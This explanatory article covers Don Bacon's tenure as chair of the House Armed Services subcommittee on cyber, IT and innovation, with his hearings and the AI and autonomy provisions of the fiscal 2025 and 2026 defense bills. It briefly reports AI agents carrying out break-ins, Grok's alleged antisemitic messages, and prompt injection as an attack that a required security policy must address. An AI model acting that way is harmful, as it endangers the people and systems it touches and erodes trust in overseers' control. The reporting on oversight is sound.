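# Don Bacon as chair of the House subcommittee on military cyber, information technology and AI

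## How Bacon got the chair and what it lets him do

Don Bacon is a Republican congressman from Omaha, Nebraska, and a retired Air Force brigadier general. Since May 2024 he has chaired the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (CITI). It is one of seven subcommittees of the House committee that writes defense policy, and it oversees the Pentagon's work on artificial intelligence (AI). Each year it drafts AI provisions for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Separate appropriations bills provide the money.

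Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so an AI provision in it is far more likely to become law than a free-standing AI bill. The NDAA also matters because many of the rules for military AI are not law. The best known, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, is a Department of Defense policy that the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A member who wants to write such a rule into law, loosen it, or find out how the department applies it will usually try to do so through the NDAA, and in the House that work often starts at CITI.

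### From Gallagher to Bacon

Bacon took over from Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who also led the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Gallagher had already held a subcommittee hearing on AI on the battlefield in July 2023, and its witnesses included Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

In March 2024 Gallagher announced that he would leave the House. The trade publication Inside Defense reported April 19 as the effective date. The chair was then vacant until early May, when Mike Rogers of Alabama, the chairman of the full committee, gave it to Bacon. Much of the first package to come out under Bacon's chairmanship was probably drafted before he arrived, because the full committee voted on its fiscal 2025 bill later that month.

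Rogers's statement on the appointment, as Inside Defense quoted it, began with Bacon's work as chairman of the Quality of Life Panel, a temporary group within the committee that had studied service members' pay, housing and family support. The panel's work was unrelated to AI, but its recommendations went into the fiscal 2025 bill, so Bacon came to CITI with recent practice in turning a study into legislative text. It was Bacon who brought up AI, naming it among the technologies he meant to advance.

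According to Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense*, Bacon joined the Air Force in 1985, specialized in electronic warfare and intelligence, and served for nearly 30 years, with five commands and four deployments. Electronic warfare involves jamming an enemy's radar, radio and satellite navigation while protecting one's own. Jamming is one of the main military arguments for autonomy, since a drone that loses its radio link must either abandon its mission or continue without its operator. In Congress, Bacon once co-chaired a working group on electronic warfare, and in 2021 he complained that until then nobody had been in charge of American operations in the electromagnetic spectrum. His military experience was with sensors and signals, and it does not make him a specialist in machine learning.

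Rogers reappointed Bacon for the new Congress on January 7, 2025. *House Armed Services Committee GOP roster announced* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that four of the seven subcommittees got new chairmen that day, so Bacon was one of three who kept their posts. Bacon's release, *Bacon Welcomes Members to Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation*, listed ten Republicans and nine Democrats on the subcommittee. Ro Khanna of California was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. A single Republican who sided with all nine Democrats could defeat the chairman in a vote, and Bacon's release described problems that needed bipartisan solutions.

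### What belongs to the subcommittee and what does not

The subcommittee dates from 2021, and some sources still use its earlier name, Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems. According to Breaking Defense, it covers offensive and defensive cyber matters, AI, information technology, software, science and technology, and the defense-wide accounts for research, development and testing, except those for missile defense. Defense-wide accounts cover research under the Pentagon's central offices and agencies, such as the research agency DARPA and the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who is responsible for getting the department to adopt AI. The Army, Navy and Air Force have separate research budgets.

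Many of the machines that carry AI also fall outside the jurisdiction of Bacon's subcommittee. Much drone and counter-drone equipment belongs to the Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces, which Rob Wittman of Virginia has chaired. That subcommittee's contribution to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* shows roughly how the two divide responsibility.

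Section 111 of that draft would give the Army 180 days to set standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect ground vehicles from small drones. Its definition of those weapons includes "autonomous kinetic effects capable of neutralizing threats with minimal operator intervention", meaning a system that shoots down drones largely on its own. Section 153 would have the Secretary of Defense set standards for a common operating system for small drones. The system would have to allow rapid deployment of autonomy functions, and the standards would have to set a baseline for aided target recognition, software that helps an operator pick out targets. Section 218 would have the department open test corridors where troops could train with drones, their autonomy software and counter-drone weapons, including when communications, spectrum and satellite navigation are degraded. Two other sections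 call for strategies, one for keeping small drones in working order and one for using large, cheap drones to carry supplies in contested areas.

Roughly, CITI handles AI as a general capability, along with the department's policies for it, while Wittman's panel handles AI built into a particular drone or Army vehicle. Wittman's panel therefore also deals with software, such as operating systems and target recognition. Some of the House bill's most direct language on autonomous weapons falls outside CITI's provisions as a result. Bacon can still argue and vote on that language because, according to Breaking Defense, he is also a member of Wittman's subcommittee, but he does not decide what goes into that subcommittee's draft.

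### From a hearing to a law

The yearly cycle begins with hearings, where a subcommittee chairman has the most freedom. He picks the subjects and most of the witnesses, presides, and asks the first questions. Hearings put officials on the record, and although they don't change the law themselves, a vague or alarming answer in March can lead lawmakers to write a provision in May.

Each subcommittee then writes its print, the package of draft provisions and report instructions it contributes to the bill. Members, the Pentagon, companies and advocacy groups send in proposals, and the chairman and his staff decide which to take up, in talks with the ranking member's staff. This is Bacon's strongest power, because a proposal in the print is part of the bill from the start and opponents have to find the votes to remove it. A proposal left out needs a sponsor and an amendment to get in.

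The prints are less helpful for working out who wrote each provision. The House Armed Services Committee draft for Tactical Air and Land Forces contains a summary, the bill language, and instructions for the committee's report. Its section numbers jump from 111 to 151 and from 323 to 1062 because each provision is already numbered for its place in the single large bill to which all the subcommittees contribute. Each section of bill text has a log number for tracking beside it, but no member's name. So a provision in a CITI print is one that Bacon accepted as chairman, but other evidence, such as a press release or a bill he introduced earlier, is needed to show whether he came up with it or wrote any of it.

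The full committee then meets for its markup, the session at which members debate, amend and vote on the whole bill. Rogers presides, and Bacon is one of several dozen members, though colleagues tend to heed him on his own subjects. Rowe (2026), in *House committee approves War Department renaming*, put the fiscal 2027 markup at more than 14 hours and roughly 900 amendments. That is about a minute for each, too little to debate them one by one. Staff of both parties sort the uncontroversial amendments into packages, and the committee approves each package "en bloc", with a single vote. Most of the bargaining over these amendments therefore takes place before the meeting. A subcommittee chairman's staff reviews those in its field and may insist that the sponsor narrow an amendment, or replace a legal requirement with a request for a briefing, before agreeing to it. The committee debates and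 votes on contested amendments separately, and the subcommittee chairman can lose those votes.

After the committee approves the bill, it goes to the House floor. The Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control, chooses which amendments the House will consider. Bacon can offer amendments, speak for his part of the bill and lobby colleagues, but he has only one of the House's 435 votes.

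The Senate Armed Services Committee meanwhile writes its own bill, and it announced the filing of its fiscal 2027 version on June 16, 2026. The two texts never match, and a provision in one often has no counterpart in the other, so negotiators from the two chambers work out a single version. Subcommittee leaders and staff settle what they can, but the chairmen and ranking members of the two full committees make the final decisions. A House provision on AI may be kept whole, merged with a Senate one, reduced to a reporting requirement, or dropped. Bacon can press for his provisions at this stage and advise on what to trade away, but he cannot insist. Both chambers then vote on the agreed text, and it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto, as it did when Donald Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act.

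Directive report language, the last part of each CITI print, does not have to go through all of these steps. It appears in the report that the House committee publishes alongside its bill. The committee typically uses it to tell an official to brief the committee or carry out a study by a certain date. The Senate does not vote on it, the president does not sign it, and it does not have the force of law. The department generally complies anyway, because the members who asked will also write next year's bill. Such language takes a chairman little effort, is fairly dependable, and is useful when he does not yet know what rule he wants.

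Statute can create an office, forbid a purchase, or attach a condition to a power, which report language cannot do. In the same House Armed Services Committee draft, section 151 would let the Secretary of Defense sign a multiyear contract for F-15EX fighters only after he certifies that every aircraft will come with its full set of spare parts and equipment. An instruction in a committee report could not hold up such a contract. Statute can also require reports, as section 111 does by giving the Army 90 days to explain its new standards to Congress. The subject of a provision is therefore a poor guide to its strength, since a ban and a briefing on the same AI system may look alike in a press release even though only the ban binds the department.

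### The end of the tenure

Bacon chose not to run again in 2026, so the fiscal 2027 bill is his last as chairman. Denise Powell, a Democrat and political organizer, won his seat on November 3, beating the Republican Brinker Harding, according to CBS News' *Democrats flip House seat held by Trump critic Don Bacon in Nebraska*. Democrats also took control of the House. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) put their gain at 44 seats as of November 22, with a few races still open. Republicans would therefore have lost the CITI chair in January 2027 even if Bacon had stayed.

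Adam Smith of Washington, who led the full committee from 2019 to 2023, will lead it again, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Khanna is the most likely successor at CITI. He is its ranking member, his district is in Silicon Valley, and he won a sixth term, as Chowdhury's *California’s Ro Khanna beats Indian American challenger Tandon* (2026) reported. That expectation is based on his rank, not an announcement, and rank does not always decide who gets the post. The Arms Control Association describes the succession on the Strategic Forces subcommittee as open because its ranking member, Seth Moulton, is leaving the House and the next most senior Democrat would have to give up the top Democratic post on another panel to replace him. Moulton is also listed directly after Khanna on CITI, so if Khanna preferred another post, the choice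 would pass to a Democrat further down the list. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026) proposes bringing back a subcommittee for oversight and investigations, which could add another post to choose from.

The Republican side of CITI will also change. Jen Kiggans of Virginia lost her seat, as Demarest and Novelly (2026) reported in *Key Pentagon priorities in peril after Democratic sweep*, and so did Jeff Crank of Colorado. Smith's statement focuses on the war with Iran, contracts, costs and the treatment of personnel, and does not mention AI. Democrats have spoken more sharply about AI on the House Oversight Committee. At a December 2 hearing that was not about military AI, they promised investigations of AI companies and new rules for them after a series of break-ins by AI agents, as Johnson (2026) reported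 in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

Bacon chairs the subcommittee until the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and the new majority would have to reintroduce it.

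## What Bacon has said and asked about military AI, drones and cyber

In The Record's interview *Rep. Don Bacon on cyber deterrence*, from around January 2025, Bacon said his priorities as chairman were to deter China in cyberspace, rebuild the military's electronic warfare, and speed up its buying of commercial software. He did not list AI as a priority, but the reasons he gave for buying software faster explain much of his approach to it.

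### Three priorities

Bacon argued that China had broken into American infrastructure and then into the phone networks, and had faced no consequences. The month before, he had written to then-Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to ask how the department was responding to Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign linked to China. He wanted Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking and network defense, to hit back harder, preferably without boasting about it.

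Bacon said the United States abandoned electronic warfare after the Gulf War because it was so dominant that it could do without jamming. "If you're in a tough fight, you've got to have EW," he said, and he thought the country was in one again. *Don Bacon*, DefenseScoop's page of coverage about him, includes two articles on his dissatisfaction with what the services have fielded.

Bacon complained that software companies with good products do not want to wait three years for payment, and that the military cannot wait that long for the products. He said the Department of Defense was ahead of the private sector in technology for most of its existence but is now behind. The department's purchasing habits date from when it was ahead, and he called them hard to change. He admitted that he had not realized how big the problem was.

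Bacon developed the point in *Rep. Bacon* (2025), an opinion article in Breaking Defense that February. He wrote that American companies now spend far more on research and development than the government does, so the Pentagon should stop paying for work that industry already finances. Its own laboratories should concentrate on military problems with no commercial market. He had lost patience with strategies, pilot programs and demonstrations that never lead to a production contract, and he blamed both Congress and the Pentagon for them. Blaming Congress was fair, since it orders many such strategies through the NDAA.

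The article lists fields in which Congress needs a clearer statement of what the military wants, including biotechnology, quantum technology, directed energy and missile defense. AI is missing from this list too, and from Bacon's January 2025 release about the subcommittee. He had named AI when he became chair, so he probably thought it mattered.

Bacon's argument about private firms fits AI better than anything he listed. Cameron Stanley, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, later told the subcommittee that leading AI companies had raised more than $120 billion in 2025 alone, and that industry had spent over $400 billion on AI infrastructure. Stanley concluded that the department should use what those companies build and not try to outspend them, which is almost exactly Bacon's position. That position is fairly definite about buying AI from companies quickly,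 but much less so about how thoroughly the department should test their models first or which decisions should stay with people. The members who asked about human control at Bacon's hearings were mostly Democrats.

### Cyber Command and the case for a new service

Bacon was blunter about cyber than about AI, even with an administration of his own party. At a hearing in May 2025, he said the country was already at war in cyberspace. He then criticized the administration for dismissing General Timothy Haugh, the head of Cyber Command, without explanation, according to the transcript in Rev's *Cyber Defense and Warfare Hearing*. His witnesses were Laurie Buckhout, the acting head of cyber policy, and Lieutenant General Joe Hartman, Haugh's acting replacement. Bacon asked them whether the department would loosen its cyber rules of engagement, which he considers too restrictive. Neither committed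 to a change.

He also defended having one officer lead both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, arguing that an attack depends on the agency's knowledge of the target. Khanna agreed.

Some people want to go further and create a separate cyber service alongside the Army, Navy and the rest. Bacon told The Record that he was "not sold on it", but some of the best evidence for a new service comes from his own hearings. In May 2025 he said that a review of the services' generals had found only one with extensive cyber experience before reaching that rank. A cyber service would also have no other needs to weigh against cyber forces. In April 2026 General Joshua Rudd, by then the head of Cyber Command, testified that some of the command's problems came from how the existing services rank cyber forces among their other needs, the legislative news service Legis1 (2026) reported.

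Bacon thinks Cyber Command can get what it needs by following the model of Special Operations Command, which has its own purchasing powers while the services supply its people. The National Academies are studying the question with the department's support.

### How often AI came up

Bacon was not yet chair when the subcommittee held its 2024 AI hearing on March 22. Gallagher presided over the hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2024). That September, Rogers took the full committee to Santa Clara, California, and led a hearing with industry on defense purchasing, although that was Bacon's subject.

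Between spring 2025 and May 2026, Bacon's subcommittee held seven public hearings. One had AI in its title, and AI was a main subject of at least one more. Of the other five, two were on cyber and one each was on biotechnology, science and technology, and information technology. A written statement from the American Legion, DeJesus (2025), in *Industry Views on Partnership with the Department of Defense*, may point to an eighth session, in June 2025, on working with industry.

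The biotechnology hearing is the one most clearly linked to a later law. It covered the final report of a national biotechnology commission, and the House Armed Services Committee's headline for Bacon's opening statement featured his call for the department to spur research in the field. A year later, Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat on the subcommittee, said the last NDAA had included some of the commission's recommendations. The same act created an office to manage the department's biotechnology work. At the science and technology hearing that spring, Bacon argued that delays in innovation were putting the military's advantage at risk.

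The hearing with AI in its title took place on May 8, 2025. Douglas Matty, who preceded Stanley, and Katie Arrington, the acting chief information officer, testified. According to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarizes hearings, Bacon opened by warning of the danger to national security if adversaries got ahead in AI and quantum computing. He described AI as a way to make sense of movements around the world as they happen, which is how a former intelligence officer might see it.

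He then asked Arrington why the military could not give up the radio spectrum between 3.1 and 3.45 gigahertz, and she answered that more than 1,100 military systems rely on it. He asked Matty about the department's program to connect data from all the services so that commanders can make joint decisions. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked how to speed up AI contracts.

Democrats asked about limits on military AI. Khanna asked how Matty's office was guiding the ethical use of AI, and Eugene Vindman of Virginia asked how the department would balance faster decisions against the law of war. In reply, Matty listed legal, ethical, technical and policy safeguards and a council of 16 nations, but did not say whether any of these checks had ever stopped a system.

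Two provisions of the fiscal 2026 NDAA address issues raised at that spring's hearings, where Bacon brought up cyber training and Khanna brought up software approvals. Section 1515 adds AI to the department's cybersecurity training, and section 1521 sets deadlines for officials who approve cloud software for its networks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The overlap suggests that the hearings may have led to the provisions but does not prove it, because Congress had been hearing complaints about both issues for years.

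The approval process is a fair test of Bacon's third priority, because a company that has sold software to the Pentagon still needs approval to run it there. On March 26, 2026, some months after the act became law, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told the subcommittee that approvals were still too slow and fragmented. Nimitz Tech (2026) reported that she partly blamed a risk-averse culture for keeping old systems in use. Bacon mentioned AI at that hearing only as one of the technologies that need sound networks.

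AI also came up at the April 21, 2026, cyber hearing with Rudd and Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy. According to Legis1, Khanna asked Rudd whether the military had used AI in a shooting incident in Iran. Rudd said he had no information and deferred to Sutton, who did not know the specifics and promised a written answer.

### The hearing of May 14, 2026

Three officials came to the science and technology hearing three weeks later: Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering; Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military; and Stanley. In his opening remarks, Bacon listed AI and autonomy among the fields in which adversaries were trying to overtake the United States, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. He also wanted to hear how the department's reorganization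 was going, after the Pentagon had put West's and Stanley's offices under Michael earlier in the year.

Michael reported that 1.4 million people had used the department's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, in its first five months. About 80,000 had used AI in the department before that. He had also just signed agreements with nearly all the leading American AI companies to put their models on classified networks.

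Bacon then asked each of the three witnesses to name something that had directly improved combat capability. Stanley chose the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources and uses AI to help staff plan operations and find targets. Every combatant command now uses it. Stanley had already told the subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had let American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Bacon thanked the witnesses and said their work was "ultimately about combat capability and what you're delivering".

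Bacon also asked about the fiscal 2027 budget, which he had heard would cut Michael's programs significantly. Michael said that he had asked for increases almost everywhere, so Bacon narrowed the question to the research budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Michael answered that the fiscal 2026 NDAA had only just given him authority over those budgets, too late to affect the 2027 request, and that he was reviewing them. Bacon asked him to report back on the cuts and their effects.

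The exchange shows that Bacon wants companies to do more of the research but also worries about what the services' own laboratories lose. Khanna had raised a related point in 2025, when he asked Matty why the government was cutting science funding for universities such as MIT while trying to stay ahead in AI. Neither the chairman nor the ranking member disputes that the country is in a race with China, but Khanna objected that the administration was weakening the research that the American lead depends on.

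### Human control over targeting

The last and hardest questions came from Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who is not on the subcommittee and had asked to join the session. She began with Directive 3000.09, which requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires rigorous testing. The directive applies to weapon systems, but Maven is used earlier, to sort through data and present possible targets to a person who makes the final decision. Jacobs argued that this can shape who dies just as surely, and she asked why the department had no equivalent directive for AI in operational decisions.

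Stanley replied that the department's rules on lethal force predate its AI and bind commanders whatever tools they use. He views AI like any other technology. He said that people and AI both make mistakes, and that the aim is to combine them to make decisions better as well as faster. He deferred to the policy office on measures to protect civilians, but said his staff considered the risk every day. Jacobs also asked Michael whether the department might weaken the directive. Michael said he was not involved in any change, but would not promise that the directive would never change.

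Stanley's answer correctly settles who is responsible, but it leaves open whether a commander who approves hundreds of machine-suggested targets a day can check them properly. Maven's strike figures do not show how long anyone spent checking each target. The same doubt has grown outside the subcommittee. On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that a human's approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for protections in the fiscal 2027 NDAA.

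Bacon did not take up Jacobs's question. Pending floor votes left little time, and he closed by telling the witnesses that they had bipartisan support and that members trusted them.

### Drones and jamming

Bacon did not ask about drones on May 14 either, and they do not appear in the Record interview or the Breaking Defense article. His views on electronic warfare are still relevant to drones because drones can be jammed. Vindman pointed to the war in Ukraine and asked West how serious the problem was for American forces.

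West's best evidence was a competition his unit had recently held under Drone Dominance, a program to buy large numbers of cheap drones. Five Ukrainian companies took part over more than 300 flights, and the winner steered its drones through fiber-optic cable, which removes the need for a radio link that could be jammed. American companies were now adding fiber optics for the next round. Autonomy is another way to deal with jamming, and West thought the military would need a variety of systems.

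The program also does much of what Bacon had demanded of Pentagon purchasing. West's unit promises in advance to buy the winning drones and has about $1.1 billion to do so, so that small companies can plan production and raise money. Of the 25 finalists, 23 were startups or new to defense work.

Vindman objected to all this buying. He read out a passage from *Foreign Affairs* in which David Petraeus, the retired general, wrote that the military was acquiring drones without working out how to organize and command autonomous forces. No joint doctrine for them existed. Bacon's article had urged the Pentagon to stop studying and start producing, but Petraeus was warning that the military can produce weapons before it knows how to fight with them. West agreed that the military needed such doctrine and said work on it was under way. The department's request of roughly $54 billion for autonomous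 systems included money for doctrine and training.

### Grok and the xAI contract

In July 2025 Bacon joined a congressional inquiry into Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over allegations of antisemitism and what the inquiry called "deeply alarming messages", according to *Rep. Bacon (R-NE)*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists.

That same summer the Pentagon's AI office, which Bacon's subcommittee oversees, signed a contract with xAI to put Grok on the department's systems. Khanna put its value at $200 million when he raised it on May 14, 2026. He was concerned about a conflict of interest, because Michael had owned xAI stock while in office and sold it in early 2026 for a gain of about 500%. Michael testified that a previous head of the AI office had signed the contract before he took charge of that office, and that after taking charge he stayed out of all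 xAI matters until he had sold the shares. Khanna asked why he had not made the recusal public, went over the dates again, and said he was satisfied. Bacon thanked Michael for his direct answers and called on the next member. Nobody at the hearing asked about the messages that had prompted the inquiry, or whether the department had tested Grok for similar behavior before giving it to troops.

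## AI and autonomy in the fiscal 2025 and 2026 defense bills

Two defense bills with prints (draft sections) from Bacon's subcommittee have become law, for fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. In both prints, the subcommittee pushed the Defense Department to use more AI, and the second also covered protecting AI systems from attack. Congress enacted two requirements about autonomous weapons in those years, but neither came from the subcommittee's prints, which contained no rules on such weapons.

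### The print Bacon inherited

When Bacon became chair in early May 2024, the fiscal 2025 print was nearly finished. The bill text in the House Armed Services Committee's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024) has drafting stamps from May 8. DiNardo's *CITI mark-up assigns DIU to establish testing and evaluation pilot program* (2024) reported the print's release on May 13. The full committee approved the whole bill, H.R. 8070, by 57 to 1 on May 22, according to the Space Foundation's *FY25 NDAA Full Committee Markup* (2024).

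Bacon may have added or removed an item, but he had only days to change the print, so it is better evidence of what Gallagher and the staff wanted than of what he wanted.

This matters most for the provisions closest to Bacon's own views. Section 219 would have the Defense Innovation Unit try a faster way of testing new products, including software. Section 213 would raise the number of technical experts the unit can hire under a special authority from 5 to 35. Section 1522 would have the department streamline its approvals for running software on its networks. Bacon argued for much the same changes in Breaking Defense nine months later, so he seems to have inherited this agenda when he became chair.

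Section 221 was the only section of the print about AI. It would require the under secretary for research and engineering to plan a secure computing environment, the "AIxBio sandbox", for testing AI models trained on biological data. The department would build it from computers it already had, as far as possible. The under secretary would then pick projects that had shown early success, such as using AI to design medical countermeasures or new materials. He would have a year from enactment to give the plan to the armed services committees. It had to cover funding, intellectual property and the choice of projects, but did not have to cover the risk that such models could help someone design a pathogen.

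In report language, the House Armed Services Committee also praised the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) for spreading software that combines data from across the services and helps commanders make decisions. The committee requested a briefing by March 1, 2025, on extending the software to more commands, but did not ask how commanders would check its output. Maven, a system of this kind, has since spread to all the combatant commands, as the committee wanted, although one briefing request is unlikely to have been the reason.

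Other AI and autonomy language in that year's House bill came from outside CITI's print. The committee's bill required officials to clarify Replicator, a program to field large numbers of cheap autonomous drones, according to the government contracting news site ExecutiveGov. A Navy section of the bill called for one official to take charge of autonomous vehicles that travel both on and under the water. Before the floor vote, the Rules Committee cleared amendments to teach service members about AI and speed up its adoption, the trade publication MeriTalk reported.

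### Reports on autonomous weapons

House and Senate negotiators put their agreed text into an unrelated bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House passed it 281 to 140 on December 11, 2024, the Senate passed it 85 to 14 a week later, and President Biden signed it on December 23.

The final law included a requirement that was not in CITI's print. Section 1066, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, requires the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons every year through 2029. The first report was due on December 31, 2025. Each report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved under Directive 3000.09, those for which they waived the review, those still under review, and those they did not approve.

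Under the directive, several senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon of this kind twice, the second time before the military fields it. Congress had reason to ask about these approvals. Since the 2023 update, the Pentagon had said little in public about which weapons had gone through the process or how they had fared, DefenseScoop (2024) reported.

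Section 1066 stops the department from keeping the review results from Congress, but it does not forbid any weapon or change the standard for approving one. A list of rejected weapons would be especially useful because it would show whether the review ever leads to a rejection. Matty did not say whether it does when he described the department's safeguards to Bacon's subcommittee in May 2025.

The requirement is in the law's general provisions title, but CITI's print had sections only for the research and cyberspace titles. The enacted text does not show which chamber or member proposed the requirement.

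### The fiscal 2026 print

Bacon had a full year to shape the next print. Rogers and Smith released it with the other six subcommittees' prints on July 11, 2025. The subcommittees held no votes that year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so the only committee vote came at the full markup on July 15, when the committee approved the bill, H.R. 3838, by 55 to 2.

The House Armed Services Committee's print of the *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act* had a subtitle on AI. Its most substantial part, section 1531, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to establish a department-wide policy on AI security and governance. The policy had to address attacks specific to AI, including tampering with a model, copying it, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the material a model processes.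 It also had to set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. A separate review, due by August 31, 2026, would examine the risks from AI software that the department's staff use with or without permission, including models from companies in hostile countries.

The second half of section 1531 concerned software bills of materials, which are inventories of the components in a program. Any department rule on them would also apply to AI where practicable. The committee's one-sentence summary of the section mentions this half but not the policy.

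The summary of section 1533, on generative AI, is also inaccurate. It describes permission to create up to 12 "lines of effort", but under the bill text the Secretary "shall carry out not less than two and not more than 12" such efforts if the money is available. Within 180 days, he would have to choose an organization to manage them. That organization would evaluate how generative AI could help with tasks such as assessing damage from battlefield images, planning missions and analyzing intelligence. The section set no testing standard or limits on use.

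By May 2026, the use of GenAI.mil far exceeded what a minimum of two efforts would have required.

The remaining AI sections were narrower:

- Section 1512 gave the department a year to add the security problems of AI to the cybersecurity training that all its personnel take annually.
- Section 1521 required it to store biological data from research it fully funds in a form that AI can use, with protections for privacy and sensitive data.
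- Section 1532 had the Army, Navy and Air Force each try commercial AI for maintaining ground vehicles, in pilot programs that would end by January 2029.

### What Bacon proposed himself

Bacon presented the print at the markup, and the Office of Rep. Don Bacon's *Bacon Lauds Progress on FY26 Defense Policy Bill* gives the speech in full. He devoted one sentence to AI, saying the provisions would "leverage AI to bolster cybersecurity skills", start new work with generative AI, and continue laying out a framework for adopting AI. That covers sections 1512 and 1533 fairly well, but he did not single out the security policy in section 1531, the part of the print most concerned with controlling AI. He spent more time on digital testing, research authority, hypersonic weapons and biotechnology, and did not mention autonomous weapons.

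The same release lists ten proposals that Bacon sponsored in the committee's bill, none of them about AI. The two on cyber matters are a plan for a joint cyber task force in the Indo-Pacific and better security for the department's mobile communications. Two others deal with manufacturing, including a reserve network of civilian manufacturers. Another would set up a center for the study of strategic deterrence and weapons of mass destruction. The rest range from the F-47 fighter to cancer prevention for military firefighters.

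Nuclear deterrence is a natural subject for Bacon because Strategic Command is headquartered at Offutt Air Force Base, just outside Omaha. The release omits at least one of his amendments, which appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2025). Bacon wanted a briefing on how the department would replace a canceled program meant to show commanders what was happening in the electromagnetic spectrum. That amendment and the cyber items match the priorities he had given The Record six months earlier.

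Wittman's subcommittee again handled most of the provisions on small drones. According to the House Armed Services Committee, the subcommittee's print included the sections on a joint office for countering small drones and on who approves drones and their components. Vindman proposed that the department assess how to integrate cheap first-person-view drones into its forces, including doctrine and training. His proposal also went into Wittman's part of the bill, according to the list of amendments in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838* (2025). Ten months later, Vindman was still pressing the department about its lack of doctrine for autonomous forces.

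### From the print to the law

The House passed its fiscal 2026 bill by 231 to 196 on September 10, 2025, and the Senate passed its own on October 9. The negotiated text was released on December 8. The House approved it two days later by 312 to 112, the Senate agreed to it without changes on December 17, and President Trump signed it the next day as Public Law 119-60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

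Parts of CITI's print made it into the law, including the training requirement, which became section 1515. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) also covers sections 1512 and 1513, the law's main provisions on securing AI systems. Section 1512 has the same subject as the print's section 1531, and section 1513 deals with security requirements for AI the department buys.

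Faster software approvals also became law, though not necessarily in the form CITI had proposed. CITI's print would have let a company or office that had waited 180 days for an answer go to an appeals board, which would take over the decision from the original official and have 90 days to rule. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of the final law, *Fostering Innovation & Technology*, describes the change only as accelerating the process. It also lists permission for the department's Office of Strategic Capital to charge fees, another idea from the print. Section 901 of the print would have given the under secretary for research and engineering more power. That section may be the source of the authority over the services' research budgets that Emil Michael later told Bacon the act had given him.

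The law's provision on autonomous weapons, Section 1061, again came from outside CITI's print. It requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon or technology and state the waiver's reason and duration. Unlike the annual reporting requirement, this duty has no end date.

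Section 1061 also amended the reporting rule Congress had enacted a year earlier. The original rule covered weapons that had received a waiver of "review by senior defense officials". Congress added the words "or any legal review" and made similar changes to the lists of weapons under review and weapons not approved. A weapon can raise problems under the law of war even if senior officials like the design, so the amended rule could cover cases that the original would have missed.

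Both rules still depend on the directive. The notice requirement also covers "any successor directive", so the department cannot avoid it by renaming the policy. But if the department dropped the senior review, it would have no waivers to report. In 2026, a proposal to revise the directive made this a practical concern.

The best-documented change of wording concerns a proposed committee on advanced AI, an idea that appears to have come from the Senate. In July 2025 a senator introduced S. 2604, a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the department. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists the Senate's NDAA as a companion bill. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the committee would have studied models and technologies "that would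 support achievement of artificial general intelligence" and planned defenses against an adversary that had it.

By December the name had become the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", which is less tied to a contested forecast. Under section 1535 of the law, summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee develops policy for adopting AI, assesses where the technology is heading, and analyzes its risks and what adversaries are doing with it. The reporting deadline remained January 31, 2027, four weeks after Bacon leaves office.

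The act also provides for a team to assess the department's AI models. CITI's print had no equivalent of either body, so it is a poor guide to what the law does about the risks of advanced AI.

### What the department has delivered

The deadlines for several of these orders have passed. The first report on autonomous weapons was due at the end of 2025, 13 days after Congress expanded it, and the second is due on December 31, 2026. The department had to form the steering committee by April 1, 2026. On the print's timetable, the AI security policy was due on June 16, 2026, and the revised training is due on December 18. The autonomous weapons reports go to congressional committees, may include a classified annex, and do not have to be published, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department has complied.

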